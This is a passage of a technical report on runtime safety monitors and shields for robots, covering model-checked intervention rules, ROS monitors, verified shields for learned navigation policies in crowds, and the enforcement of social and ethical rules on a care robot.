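Brakes take time to work, so the designer adds a warning region just below the limit, from V0 − m to V0. The margin m must cover the most the speed can rise before the brakes take hold. If the base can accelerate at 1 m/s² and the brakes take hold 0.2 seconds after the speed enters the warning region, m must be at least 0.2 m/s. The arm's position has no margin, because the sensor detects only whether the arm is folded or extended.

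Three speed ranges and two arm positions give six states. A warning state is one from which the robot could reach the forbidden state in a single step. In 2014, Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, derived the following rules for the three warning states:

| Speed of the base | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| below V0 − m | no intervention | no intervention |
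| V0 − m to V0 | block the arm | brake |
| V0 or more | block the arm | forbidden state |

The two interventions depend on each other. Braking is certain to work only if the speed has just entered the warning region. Blocking the arm prevents it from extending while the base is already travelling just below V0, when braking might come too late.

### Testing that the rules are safe and permissive

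Machin and colleagues find such rules with a model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of states in a model. Their model includes everything the robot could physically do, even in response to commands from faulty software. Each intervention removes some of these possibilities.

They write the requirements in computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL that describes all the paths the future may take. A means "on every path" and E means "on at least one path", while G and F again stand for "always" and "eventually". With s as any state except the forbidden one, the formulas are:

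- `AG ¬forbidden`: the robot never reaches the forbidden state.
- `EF s`: the robot can reach s from its starting state.
- `AG EF s`: the robot can reach s from every state it may get into.
- `AG EF (s ∧ EG s)`: the robot can also remain in s.

The first formula expresses safety, and the others express increasingly strict degrees of permissiveness. The engineer defines only the forbidden state, and the tool generates the permissiveness formulas for all other states. By default, the tool does not require that the robot be able to remain in every state, since that would usually leave no solution.

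Suppose the monitor can only brake. Braking whenever the speed enters the warning region is safe, but the base can never exceed V0, even with the arm folded. `AG EF s` is therefore false when `s` is the state "fast with folded arm", and the tool rejects the strategy. If the monitor can also block the arm, the robot can reach that state.

Engineers can search for a strategy step by step. The model checker produces a path to the forbidden state, the engineer picks a warning state on that path, and the tool suggests interventions that would cut the path. The engineer repeats this until no path to the forbidden state remains. An automatic search tries combinations of interventions and drops any that cannot lead to a solution. For the arm rule, it found three strategies. Machin and colleagues chose the one in the table because it has only one state in which the robot cannot remain, the one where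 it brakes.

LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* mentions that the group also tried solving a game between the monitor and an adversary, much as shield synthesis does, but gave it up for performance reasons. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022) later used probabilistic model checking to generate the safety controller for a mobile robot working beside an operator in a prototype manufacturing cell.

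Permissiveness in this sense is weaker than the minimal interference that Bloem and colleagues require of a shield. It ensures that the robot can still reach every useful state, but the monitor may force it to take a long route. The test is also too strict for some tasks. If the robot never needs to drive faster than V0, the brakes alone are enough. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* (2018) therefore adapts the test to the robot's tasks, so that the search finds more strategies.

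### Invariants without a solution

For some invariants, no strategy exists until someone changes the robot or the rule. The KUKA robot carries open boxes, which it must not tilt too far because parts could fall on someone. At first the monitor could only stop the arm from rotating, so a gripper that was already tilted could still pick up a box. One solution was to apply the rule only outside the storage area, since parts dropped inside it would not fall far. A better one was to let the monitor lock the gripper, which made the original rule enforceable.

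Another invariant sets a lower speed limit while boxes are on the base. The monitor can brake, but it cannot control whether a box is there, so the only safe strategy was to keep the robot below the lower limit even when it was empty. When Machin and colleagues assumed that only the robot's own arm places boxes on the base, the search returned 32 strategies. A worker who puts a box on the moving robot by hand breaks that assumption. A waiter who adds a bowl to the tray of a passing serving robot would break a similar one.

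Large models are also a problem. The Sterela robot's collision rule distinguishes five zones around the robot and has 94 warning states. The thorough search could not finish in a realistic time, and a faster version stopped after four minutes without finding a solution. Masson then wrote the rules by hand, and the model checker confirmed that they were safe and permissive, so the tool can still be useful for checking rules it cannot find.

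Machin and colleagues also assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect. In July 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler who had fallen to the ground. Masson writes that the robot was unable to detect the child.

### Rules whose interventions conflict

SMOF handles each invariant separately to keep the models small, so two rules may require incompatible actions. Masson gives the example of a self-driving car with one rule to brake when the car in front is too close and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. Both may apply at once in dense traffic.

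The engineer finds such conflicts by merging the models. If two of them divide the robot's speed into different ranges, the merged model uses the thresholds of both. When one rule lowers the speed and another raises it, the model has no possible next state, and the model checker reports an error.

Other conflicts don't appear in the model, because the interventions affect different variables. For example, one rule might open a household robot's gripper to free a trapped finger while another swings the arm away from a person, causing the robot to throw whatever it was holding. The tool can list the interventions that may coincide, but an expert has to judge them. If the expert declares two interventions i and j incompatible, the model checker can test `AG ¬(i ∧ j)`, which means they never occur together.

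The merged model must also pass the permissiveness test again, since one rule may block a state that another left open. Masson found no conflicts among the rules for the Sterela robot's four invariants. These checks cover only what the robot's actuators can do together. If ethical rules conflict, somebody has to decide which rule matters more.

### Attaching the rules to robot software

SMOF produces a specification, which programmers have to connect to the robot. In ROS, separate programs exchange messages. ROSRV, a tool from 2014, has a central component that supervises these programs and routes their messages through monitors, which can stop a dangerous command before it reaches the motors.

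Researchers in Denmark wanted to keep safety rules out of the main program. *Rule-based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (2016) presents DeROS, a small language in which developers declare each rule with a corrective action. An earlier paper, *Towards Rule-Based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots*, explains that the researchers chose a simple language over temporal logic so non-experts could use it.

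SOTER, a framework that Desai, Ghosh and colleagues presented in 2019 and tested on drones, switches between whole controllers. The programmer pairs an untrusted controller, which may be a learned policy, with a simpler trusted one. A decision module switches to the trusted controller if the robot might otherwise leave the safe region before the module can act again, and switches back once the robot is well inside the region.

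*ROSMonitoring in Action* describes a monitor for ROS 2 robots that enforces a rule much like the KUKA arm rule. In simulation, a mobile manipulator may start driving only if its arm is in a safe configuration. While it drives, the monitor rejects new requests to move the arm or open the gripper. The developers did not have to change the navigation software, the arm software or the controllers. But the rule is coarser than SMOF's, which allows the robot to drive slowly with its arm extended.

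The monitor can reject a request that the arm software has not yet accepted. Once the software has accepted the request, the monitor has to send a cancellation, because suppressing progress messages does not stop the arm. It must also send a valid reply to the program that made the request, which would otherwise keep waiting. Each intercepted message is held while the monitor checks it, and in the tests the total delay grew roughly in proportion to the number of requests. The tests ran requests one at a time, so they don't show how quickly the monitor could cancel a movement on a busy robot.

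Such a monitor depends on the same messages as the software it checks. Masson describes a tour-guide robot that worked for five months with a more independent monitor, which ran on separate hardware. *Safe-ROS* (2025) also separates the monitor from that software by adding a formally verified safety function to a robot that runs ROS. The paper tests one requirement, that an inspection robot in a nuclear facility stops when it gets too close to an obstacle. It leaves open whether the sensor data behind the decision to stop are valid.

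### A monitor with its own proof

Even if the specification is correct, a programmer can make mistakes when turning it into code. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, avoids this step by writing the monitor in Lean 4, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. The definitions that run as the monitor are the same ones that the proofs are about. The monitor compares its inputs with fixed thresholds, assigns one of four risk levels and selects an action:

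| Risk level | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | none of those below | continue |
| Warning | person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | reduce speed |
| Danger | person within the stop distance, or contact force too high | protective stop |
| Emergency | emergency signal | emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main properties of the monitor for every possible input: it selects only actions that the policy permits at the current risk level, it lets the robot continue unrestricted only if that level is "safe", and it selects the mildest permitted action. The monitor also gave the expected results in seven scenarios from collaborative assembly. Rashid has not yet connected it to a physical robot or live sensors.

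The proofs cover the steps from the input values to the action, and they assume that the sensor values are accurate and the thresholds suitable. Suppose an engineer sets the warning distance to 1 m and the stop distance to 0.5 m. If the robot is driving at 1 m/s and a person 0.6 m away is walking towards it, the monitor only reduces the speed. All the theorems still hold, although this robot would need a separation of 1.77 m according to the formula for the serving robot.

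The monitor evaluates each moment separately and has no model of how people and robots move, so the proofs cannot show that the robot will stop in time. SMOF examines sequences of states, but its result depends on someone having calculated the margin correctly. Used together, SMOF would supply the rules and Lean would prove that the code follows them.

### When stopping is the wrong action

Stopping is the usual fallback action, but it can make an injury worse. Malm and colleagues (2010), cited by Masson, found that most accidents between people and robots involved crushing a person against an object. If an arm has pinned somebody against a kitchen counter and the robot shuts down, that person stays trapped. LeanSafeHRC's policy has this weakness because it allows only stopping when the contact force is too high. Moving the arm back a little would often be better, but the monitor would need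 a reliable way to move the arm and to check that nobody is behind it.

Stopping can also end the task. The Sterela robot must not enter certain parts of the airfield, and the monitor can enforce this rule only with a full stop. A robot that stops near a forbidden zone stays there until a person moves it. The problem showed up at design time, when SMOF found no strategy that passed the default permissiveness test, and Masson had to use the weaker requirement `EF s`. This may be acceptable on an airfield with an operator on duty. In a home, a robot that stops this way in the bathroom doorway at night blocks the way for an older person who lives alone.

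SMOF was partly a response to monitors that could do little more than cut the power irreversibly. According to LAAS-CNRS, the researchers wanted the monitor to be able to activate and release interventions as the robot's state changes. The robot can then resume work without help if the danger passes.

If the danger does not pass, the robot needs a new plan. DeROS stops the robot whenever it breaks a rule, so Rizwan, Reichenbach and Krueger extended the language in *ROSSMARie* (2023) with strategies for recovering without human help. Rizwan, in *Enhancing robot autonomy*, distinguishes four responses to a hazard:

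- **Adaptive:** the robot changes its behaviour for a while, for example by slowing down or making a small detour around a person.
- **Self-recovering:** the robot takes steps to get its task going again, such as going back and finding another route.
- **Temporary:** the robot stops and resumes when the hazard has gone.
- **Terminal:** the robot stops for good, for instance after falling over.

Rizwan tried this approach on a medicine delivery robot, which encountered hazards at four points. At one, slowing down was enough. At another, the robot retracted and switched to a different controller. At the remaining two, it stopped and went back while its planner looked for another route. The planner found a longer route in one case but none in the other, and the delivery failed. The safety monitor responded faster than the planner, which supports leaving the immediate reaction to the monitor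 and the search for a new route to the planner. Four hazards are too few to estimate how often recovery would succeed.

A recovery movement can create a new hazard. A robot that backs away from one person may hit another behind it, especially if its sensors mainly cover the front and sides. Masson's rules for the Sterela robot forbid driving backwards for this reason, so that robot could not recover by backing up along its path.

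## A robot navigating among people: a shield that always has a safe action

A robot that steers through a room under a learned policy needs finer corrections than braking or blocking an arm, such as turning a little less or driving a few centimetres less far. The shield in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) makes such corrections. Before the robot starts, a program checks that the shield will always find an allowed action.

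The shield was tested in simulation on a wheeled robot that must reach a target in an unfamiliar room without a map. The robot knows its own position and the target's, and it senses obstacles with a lidar, a laser scanner that casts 23 rays around the robot. At each step the policy chooses two real numbers, one for how far to turn and one for how far to drive. The obstacles never move, so the results don't show how well the shield would work around people.

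Ordinary testing can miss faults in such policies. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies on this task and as many on a simpler one called Particle World. The five best Particle World policies had no collisions in 100 trials, but a verification program found inputs that would make each of them hit a wall.

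### Why a finite table does not suit real distances

A shield computed from plain LTL looks up the robot's state in a finite table. The corridor example at the start of the report needed only one distance and four speeds, but this robot measures 23 distances. Dividing a 3 m range into 10 cm cells gives 30²³ possible combinations of readings, or about 10³⁴. Even if each reading can only be "near" or "far", there are 8.4 million combinations, and the robot could hardly steer with such coarse readings.

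Large cells also waste space, because the shield has to round every distance down to be safe. With half-metre cells, a gap of 0.95 m between two tables counts as 0.5 m, so the shield blocks a robot half a metre wide from driving through. The actions can be too coarse as well. If the shield can choose only between "sharp left", "straight on" and "sharp right", it cannot replace a dangerous right turn with a gentler one.

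### Rules over real numbers

LTL modulo theories keeps the operators of LTL but allows comparisons between numbers where plain LTL has only true-or-false statements. A "theory" here is a kind of arithmetic, such as whole-number or real-number arithmetic. For example, `G (distance < 1 → X (speed < 0.3))` means that whenever an obstacle is closer than 1 m, the robot's speed at the next step is below 0.3 m/s.

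Kim and colleagues encode collision avoidance separately for turning and driving, since their simulated robot first turns and then drives. If any ray measures less than a threshold for that ray, the robot may not turn right. The thresholds come from the area that the robot's body sweeps in its widest turn, and a mirrored rule covers left turns. For driving forward, the rule for each ray in front is:

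l |cos θ| ≤ W/2 → a + H < l |sin θ|

Here l is the distance the ray measures, θ is the ray's angle after the turn (counted from the robot's left, so that 90° is straight ahead), W is the robot's width, a is the proposed driving distance and H is the lidar's forward offset. The left side tests whether the obstacle is in the robot's path. If it is, the right side limits how far the robot may drive.

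Suppose the robot is 0.5 m wide, H is 0.2 m and a ray at 80° measures 0.9 m. The obstacle is 0.9 × cos 80° = 0.16 m off the robot's centre line, which is less than half the robot's width (0.25 m), so it is in the way. It lies 0.9 × sin 80° = 0.89 m ahead, and the robot may drive just under 0.69 m. An obstacle at the same distance but at 60° would be 0.45 m off the centre line, and the robot would pass it.

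Another rule prevents loops by forbidding the robot from repeating roughly the same action at roughly the same position and heading within a set number of steps. To enforce this, the shield must store the robot's recent positions and actions.

### Checking that an allowed action always exists

Rules can be satisfiable without being realizable. Rules are satisfiable if the robot can obey them in at least one possible course of events, but to be realizable they must always leave it an allowed action, whatever happens around it.

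Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues illustrate this in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* with an input x and an output y, both whole numbers. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x. Suppose x is 5 at the first step and 10 at the second. The second y must then be above 9 and at most 10, so only 10 is allowed, and a shield would replace a proposed 11 with 10. These rules are realizable because a system that always outputs 10 obeys them. If the first rule instead required y to be above 10, the same two inputs would leave no allowed output.

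To check this automatically, a program replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that records which combinations of these variables the system can bring about for each kind of input. The result is an ordinary LTL specification that existing synthesis programs can process, and it is realizable exactly when the original is.

The check is harder for rules with memory, and it may never finish if their formulas refer to earlier numbers. An engineer would naturally use such a formula to describe the robot's motion, since its current position is its previous position plus its previous movement. Kim and colleagues therefore rewrite these formulas in terms of the next step. If the current position plus the chosen movement falls in a certain region, the robot will be in that region at the next step. They proved that the check always finishes for rules of this form. The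 method requires the relevant part of the robot's motion to be fully predictable, which it isn't if a wheel slips on a wet floor.

The check found a problem that tests missed. The researchers ran the shield for 500 episodes with different settings of the loop rule and counted the episodes in which it ran out of allowed actions. With a memory of 100 steps and actions grouped coarsely into 3 cells, it ran out in 336 episodes. With the same memory and 30 cells it never did, but the check showed that it could. A long memory can presumably rule out, one by one, the few actions that the collision rules allow in a tight corner. For the other experiments, the researchers chose settings that passed the check.

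The check may also reject usable rules. It covers every combination of readings and memories, including those that a shielded robot would never reach.

### Finding the nearest allowed action

While the robot drives, the shield inserts the current readings into the formulas. If the policy's action breaks one of them, an optimiser looks for the allowed action whose turn is closest to the one the policy chose. If the policy wants to turn 10° to the right and the rules forbid right turns, the closest allowed turn is 0°, provided the robot can then obey the other rules. If the optimiser finds nothing within its time limit, a simpler solver supplies any allowed action, which may be much less useful for reaching the target.

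Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish two ways to build such a shield. One computes a single strategy and replaces every action that departs from it, including some harmless ones. The other computes the whole safe set and is more permissive, but takes longer to compute.

Speed is still a weakness. The 2024 version of Kim and colleagues' paper lists the time needed to compute a safe alternative as an open problem and gives no figure in milliseconds. Corsi and colleagues timed a similar shield on a laptop. When it checked every action, episodes took 4.4 to 4.8 times as much computing time in the navigation task and 31 to 40 times as much in Particle World. The shield changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions in Particle World, so most of that time went into checking actions that were already safe.

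They reduced the overhead by finding in advance the input regions where the policy is safe without the shield, then running the shield only outside them. In the navigation task, this cut the overhead factor to between 1.5 and 3.6. However, for that task they relied on a statistical estimate instead of formally verifying those regions, which weakens the guarantee.

Rodríguez and colleagues report much shorter times, averaging about 0.16 milliseconds per output across 13 specifications from earlier work. That is fast enough for almost any robot, but we can't infer from it how long the shield would need with 23 distances and a memory of past steps.

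### Collisions and success rates

Kim and colleagues tested two fully trained policies, two stopped partway through training and one with its lidar data removed. The shield had lidar data in every case. Each entry gives the percentage of runs that reached the target, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision.

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with nearest turn |
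|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Without lidar | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The collision rules alone hardly change how often the four policies with lidar succeed. Runs that would have ended in a crash mostly end instead with the robot swinging back and forth until time runs out. The loop rule gets some of these robots moving again. Choosing the nearest turn helps the policy without lidar most, probably because the shield corrects it so often.

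With the full shield, that policy still collided in about 1 percent of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the lidar did not detect and suggest adding rays. With 23 rays, neighbouring rays are more than half a metre apart at a distance of 2 m, so a chair leg or a person's shin easily fits between them.

The researchers also trained policies with a method that penalises collisions, but even the five best of 50 collided in 5 to 9 percent of runs, so the shield was still necessary.

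### The assumption about people

The realizability check allows the lidar readings to change in any way from one step to the next, so the shield always has an allowed action, even when a person suddenly appears. But the formulas that define which actions are allowed assume that obstacles stay still during each step. The robot can therefore obey every formula and still hit a person who is walking towards it.

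The obvious fix is to subtract the distance a person could cover in one step. If a step lasts 0.2 seconds and people walk at up to 1.5 m/s, the shield must subtract 0.3 m from each measured distance. In the example above, the robot may then drive 0.39 m instead of 0.69 m. The shield must also check a wider path, since people can step in from the side.

This repair can make the rules unrealizable. When a person is 0.4 m ahead of the lidar, the adjusted distance is 0.1 m, which is less than the 0.2 m offset, so even standing still breaks the formula. The designer has to apply the rule only when the robot is moving, as in the corridor example at the start of the report. A real robot also needs braking distance, which a rule for a single step doesn't provide.

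Taken literally, the loop rule forbids a robot from standing still again until enough steps have passed since it last did so. This is harmless next to a wall, but when the robot is next to a person using a walking frame, standing still for several seconds may be the best thing to do. A service robot would therefore need an exception for waiting.

Kim and colleagues tested moving obstacles in Particle World, where four agents cross to opposite sides while keeping a minimum distance from each other. The shield reduced the share of runs ending in a collision from 34–47 percent to zero and raised the success rate from 53–66 percent to 93–97 percent. But these agents can observe the whole scene and are all tasked with keeping their distance, which one cannot assume of people in a hospital corridor.

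### The freezing robot problem

Suppose the designer cautiously assumes that a person may walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction for 1 second. The places the person could reach form a circle with a radius of 1.5 m. In a corridor 2.4 m wide, a person in the middle is 1.2 m from each wall, so the circle covers the full width. At the walls it still extends √(1.5² − 1.2²) = 0.9 m along the corridor in both directions. A robot that has to avoid every place the person might reach can approach this area but not pass through it, even if the person is standing still.

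Trautman and Krause (2010) named the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops. Trautman's Caltech thesis adds that the robot may instead take an extreme detour, which can be more dangerous than stopping. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

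Trautman shows that better forecasts alone would not prevent freezing, although they would shrink the circle. Even if the robot knew each person's path exactly, it could find no way past a group walking shoulder to shoulder. People get through such groups because the others move aside a little. A planner that treats everyone's path as fixed cannot account for this, so it will always freeze in a dense enough crowd.

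### Ways to keep the robot moving

A robot doesn't have to predict a full second ahead if it can stop sooner. At 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², it stops within 0.45 seconds. In that time a person covers about 0.68 m. If the person is walking half a metre from one wall and half their body width is a quarter of a metre, the one-second horizon leaves only 15 cm free along the other wall. The shorter horizon leaves almost a metre, so the robot can pass.

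The shorter horizon gives only passive safety, and the robot still freezes in a crowd. If people are scattered at random at a density of one per square metre, the nearest is 0.5 m away on average, which is closer than 0.68 m.

Another reply is to count only contact that the robot causes. Passive safety already excuses a robot that is standing still. A looser rule would also excuse a moving robot if a person stepped sideways into it at the last moment. The robot could then drive alongside people in a narrow corridor, as people walk alongside each other. But the rule shifts part of the duty of care to the person, and some people cannot fulfill it, such as a blind visitor or the boy in Pocheon who was looking back. The designer also has to define "cause" precisely enough for a program to evaluate it in a fraction of a second.

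A robot can use a learned model to predict how people usually move, instead of assuming they could go in any direction. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, describes a model that predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It treats combinations of paths that bring anyone too close to someone else as unlikely, so it predicts that people will make room. The team tested it in 488 runs over about three months, in which a robot had to travel 6 m through a university cafeteria crowd at lunchtime. At densities near one person per square metre, their best version performed about as well as a human operator with a remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a purely reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

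The method gives up the guarantee of safety. It assumes that its predictions describe people correctly, which Trautman and colleagues concede is presumably untrue. It also works only if people notice the robot. In a crowd, the cafeteria's patrons hardly noticed it at first, so the researchers gave it a head with a sun hat and a tablet for a face. The trial had favourable conditions, with overhead cameras tracking the crowd and an operator walking within a few metres of the robot. The operator's presence probably influenced how people behaved.

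The best compromise is probably to use prediction for planning and the braking rule for the shield. If a prediction is wrong, the robot stops unnecessarily or takes a poor route, but the shield doesn't rely on the prediction to avoid a collision. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly. A learned policy picks a group of pedestrians going the robot's way, and a short-horizon planner follows them safely. In simulations based on recorded and synthetic crowds, the robot froze less often than with the comparison methods.

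### Recent tests of filters in crowds

*CN-CBF* (2026) presents a safety filter that uses neural networks to estimate the boundary of the safe set around moving people. The filter corrects commands 250 times a second, while the planners in the comparison run 20 times a second. Engineers can take the limits on pedestrians' speed and turning rate from recordings of crowds. This shrinks the area treated as reachable by a person, but someone who suddenly runs may exceed the limits.

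*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* tests this filter among 5, 10 and 15 simulated pedestrians who never avoid the robot, in 100 scenarios for each crowd size. The filter corrected a simple controller that drove straight for the goal and ignored people. Its advantage over four planners grew as the crowd became denser. But the filter has no realizability check. When it cannot satisfy its safety condition, it relaxes the condition as much as necessary, so the robot always receives a command, but that command may not meet the original condition.

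Tests with real people are rarer. In *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026), a physical robot crossed a space of about 6 m among six pedestrians who moved independently of it. It reached its goal without colliding, freezing, or repeatedly stopping and starting. This is encouraging, but a single crossing with six people is too little evidence to tell how often the method would fail in a busy clinic.

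A robot with learned navigation may also face more pedestrians than it did in training, as could easily happen in a hospital lobby at the start of visiting hours. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) examines this case.

### Why "deliver the parcel eventually" is harder

A robot that never moves obeys the rule "never hit anyone" but delivers nothing. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must not drop a parcel but should also eventually deliver it.

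Delivery is a liveness property, so a robot that circles in the lobby doesn't break the rule at any particular step. A fixed list of allowed actions would either permit endless circling or forbid harmless detours.

Anand and colleagues solve this by counting. Their shield works with policies that assign a probability to each action. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For actions that the robot may take only a limited number of times, it lowers the probability with each use. For actions that lead towards the goal, it raises the probability each time the robot passes up the opportunity:

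new weight = policy's probability + γ × missed opportunities

The shield then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 and removes actions whose probability is at or below a threshold. The parameter γ controls how strongly the shield adjusts the weights.

Suppose the policy takes the lobby exit with a probability of 0.2 and keeps circling with a probability of 0.8. With γ = 0.1, the exit's weight after 5 missed opportunities is 0.7, and rescaling gives a probability of 0.7 / 1.5 = 0.47. After 20 missed opportunities, the probability is 0.73. With a threshold of 0.1, the shield removes circling after 70 missed opportunities, and the robot has to leave. Operators can change γ while the robot is working, for instance raising it so that the robot leaves sooner if the parcel contains urgent medicine.

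The proof requires a known, finite map of states and actions. On such maps, the method handled up to 2.2 million states after about an hour of advance computation. Anand and colleagues also tried it on a simulated lunar lander whose motion they described only crudely, so the proof did not apply. The lander touched down on its pad in 10.5 percent of 200 runs without a shield, in 31 percent with a safety shield and in 87 percent with the new shield.

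If the model allows a person to stand in a doorway forever, "deliver the parcel eventually" is not realizable. The designer has to assume that the doorway repeatedly becomes free and stays free long enough for the robot to get through. The robot can't force its way past the person, because the shield still blocks every unsafe action.

### Rules about speed, acceleration and jerk

A robot that keeps moving should also move smoothly, especially if it carries soup or a passenger holds on to it. Most shields classify single states as safe or unsafe, so an engineer who wants a rule about acceleration has to add speed to the model by hand. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compute shields directly from limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

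The shield calculates these quantities from the robot's recent positions. Speed is the difference between two successive positions, acceleration the difference between two successive speeds, and jerk the difference between two successive accelerations. A robot that moves through positions 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6 has speeds of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a constant acceleration of −1. A robot that moves through positions 0, 3, 6 and 6 has the same top speed and final position, but it stops with an acceleration of −3. Both robots can meet the same limits on position and top speed, but a limit of 2 on braking forbids the second robot's abrupt stop.

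For each further level, the shield must remember one more position. For acceleration it stores the last two, and the position it is about to approve is the third. Cano and colleagues proved that, in general, less memory is not enough. Because the number of possible histories grows quickly, they solve the levels in order and discard histories that already break a simpler rule. On a grid of 470 by 120 cells, this took 19 seconds, while solving all levels at once took 48 seconds. One of their ten test problems exceeded the 60-second limit with every method.

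The vehicles were simulated on grids with walls and obstacles but no people. Shields with more levels kept the vehicles away from high speeds and sharp turns, so they took longer to arrive.

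## A care robot with social and ethical rules

The rules so far concern distances, speeds, loads and the position of an arm. A robot that works with patients also needs rules of conduct, such as when to close the door or whom to tell about a patient's blood sugar. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a system that enforces nine such rules on a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. In the paper's scenario, the robot helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and a training programme. It shows exercises on a screen, counts repetitions with a camera, delivers meals and receives heart rate, activity and glucose trends from a smartwatch.

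SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Townsend, Calinescu and colleagues introduced SLEEC rules in 2022 to turn principles such as privacy and dignity into instructions a robot can carry out.

### If, then, unless

A SLEEC rule consists of a default and a list of exceptions. In the standard example, a nursing home resident asks the robot to open the curtains. By default, the robot opens them. If the resident is undressed, it refuses and explains why, but if the resident is also highly distressed, it opens them. The first exception puts privacy above the resident's request, and the second puts relief from distress above privacy.

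Most of the nine rules require the robot to act, whereas a typical shield only forbids actions. For example, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they have to wait. If the patient's glucose is low, it instead brings an approved snack and informs the nurse. Some rules include a deadline. At mealtimes, for example, the robot should gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes or alert a nurse.

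### How people arrive at the rules

The process begins with broad principles and a list of what the robot can do. Some capabilities create problems, such as a camera that detects falls but also films visitors. Other capabilities are needed but missing. For example, a robot that can tell when a patient is unwell should also be able to call someone.

The experts then look for something the robot can detect or do that represents each principle. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, call this a proxy. For example, asking for a person's assent is a proxy for respecting their autonomy. The experts write a first set of rules from the proxies, then search for situations in which a rule would do harm or conflict with another principle. They add an exception or a new rule for each such situation and stop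 when nobody finds further concerns.

For example, the rule for starting a training session requires the robot, by default, to greet the patient in their own language and begin. If the patient values privacy, the robot closes the door first. But closing the door can make a warm room more uncomfortable, so if the room is warm, the robot should ask whether it may leave the door open. Two further rules cover the patient's answer.

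### From a condition to an obligation

While the robot works, a monitor turns sensor readings into conditions that are true or false. For example, a room at 26 °C or more counts as "too warm". When a condition changes, a component called the enforcer passes it to the rule model. The rule model is an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can execute directly. It returns obligations such as "alert the nurse", which an executor translates into tasks. The robot's own software carries out these tasks ahead of anything it had planned.

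Unlike a shield that keeps the robot inside its safe set, SLEEC@run.time lets the robot enter a state where at least one rule applies, which De Sanctis and colleagues call ethics-critical, and then issues obligations that lead it out. This works for a greeting or a reminder, which can come a moment late, but not for medical data that the robot has already given to the wrong person. The rule on data therefore applies as soon as somebody asks for the data, before the robot shares anything.

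### Rule S2: a patient who stops exercising

Rule S2 applies during training. In slightly shortened form, it reads:

- IF the patient is not exercising, THEN show the next exercise after a minute's rest,
- UNLESS they did too few repetitions, IN WHICH CASE encourage them,
- UNLESS the robot has already encouraged them, IN WHICH CASE ask on the touchscreen how they want to continue,
- UNLESS the exercises have caused physical problems, IN WHICH CASE suspend the session and alert the nurse.

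One would expect physical problems to bring the nurse in every case. But in the published code that builds the rules, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold as well. With three exceptions there are eight possible situations, and the code treats them as follows:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problems? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes or no | yes or no | shows the next exercise after a minute |
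| yes | no | yes or no | encourages the patient |
| yes | yes | no | asks how to continue |
| yes | yes | yes | suspends the session and alerts the nurse |

Physical problems occur in four of the eight situations, but the robot alerts the nurse in only one. A patient who has finished all the repetitions but has a sharp pain in the knee sees the next exercise a minute later. If a patient stops early because of the pain, the robot first encourages them to go on.

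De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately have the robot try encouragement before it checks for physical problems, so that its response is proportionate. This order is meant to avoid needless interruptions and to distinguish a passing lack of motivation from a real physical problem. They add that the robot's ordinary mission logic, rather than the SLEEC rules, should handle severe problems.

This reasoning makes sense for a patient who stops early and looks bored, but not for one who has done everything the robot asked, since there is no lack of motivation to rule out. Obligations also take precedence over planned tasks, so if severe problems are left to the mission logic, the designer has to make sure that an obligation to show the next exercise cannot displace the response to a patient who has collapsed.

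### Where to put the brackets

The code follows a logical analysis by Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. They read a rule as a set of nested brackets, so that each exception modifies only the one before it. With C₀ as the condition that triggers the rule, C₁ and C₂ as the conditions of two exceptions and O₀ to O₂ as the corresponding obligations, the rule becomes:

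- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

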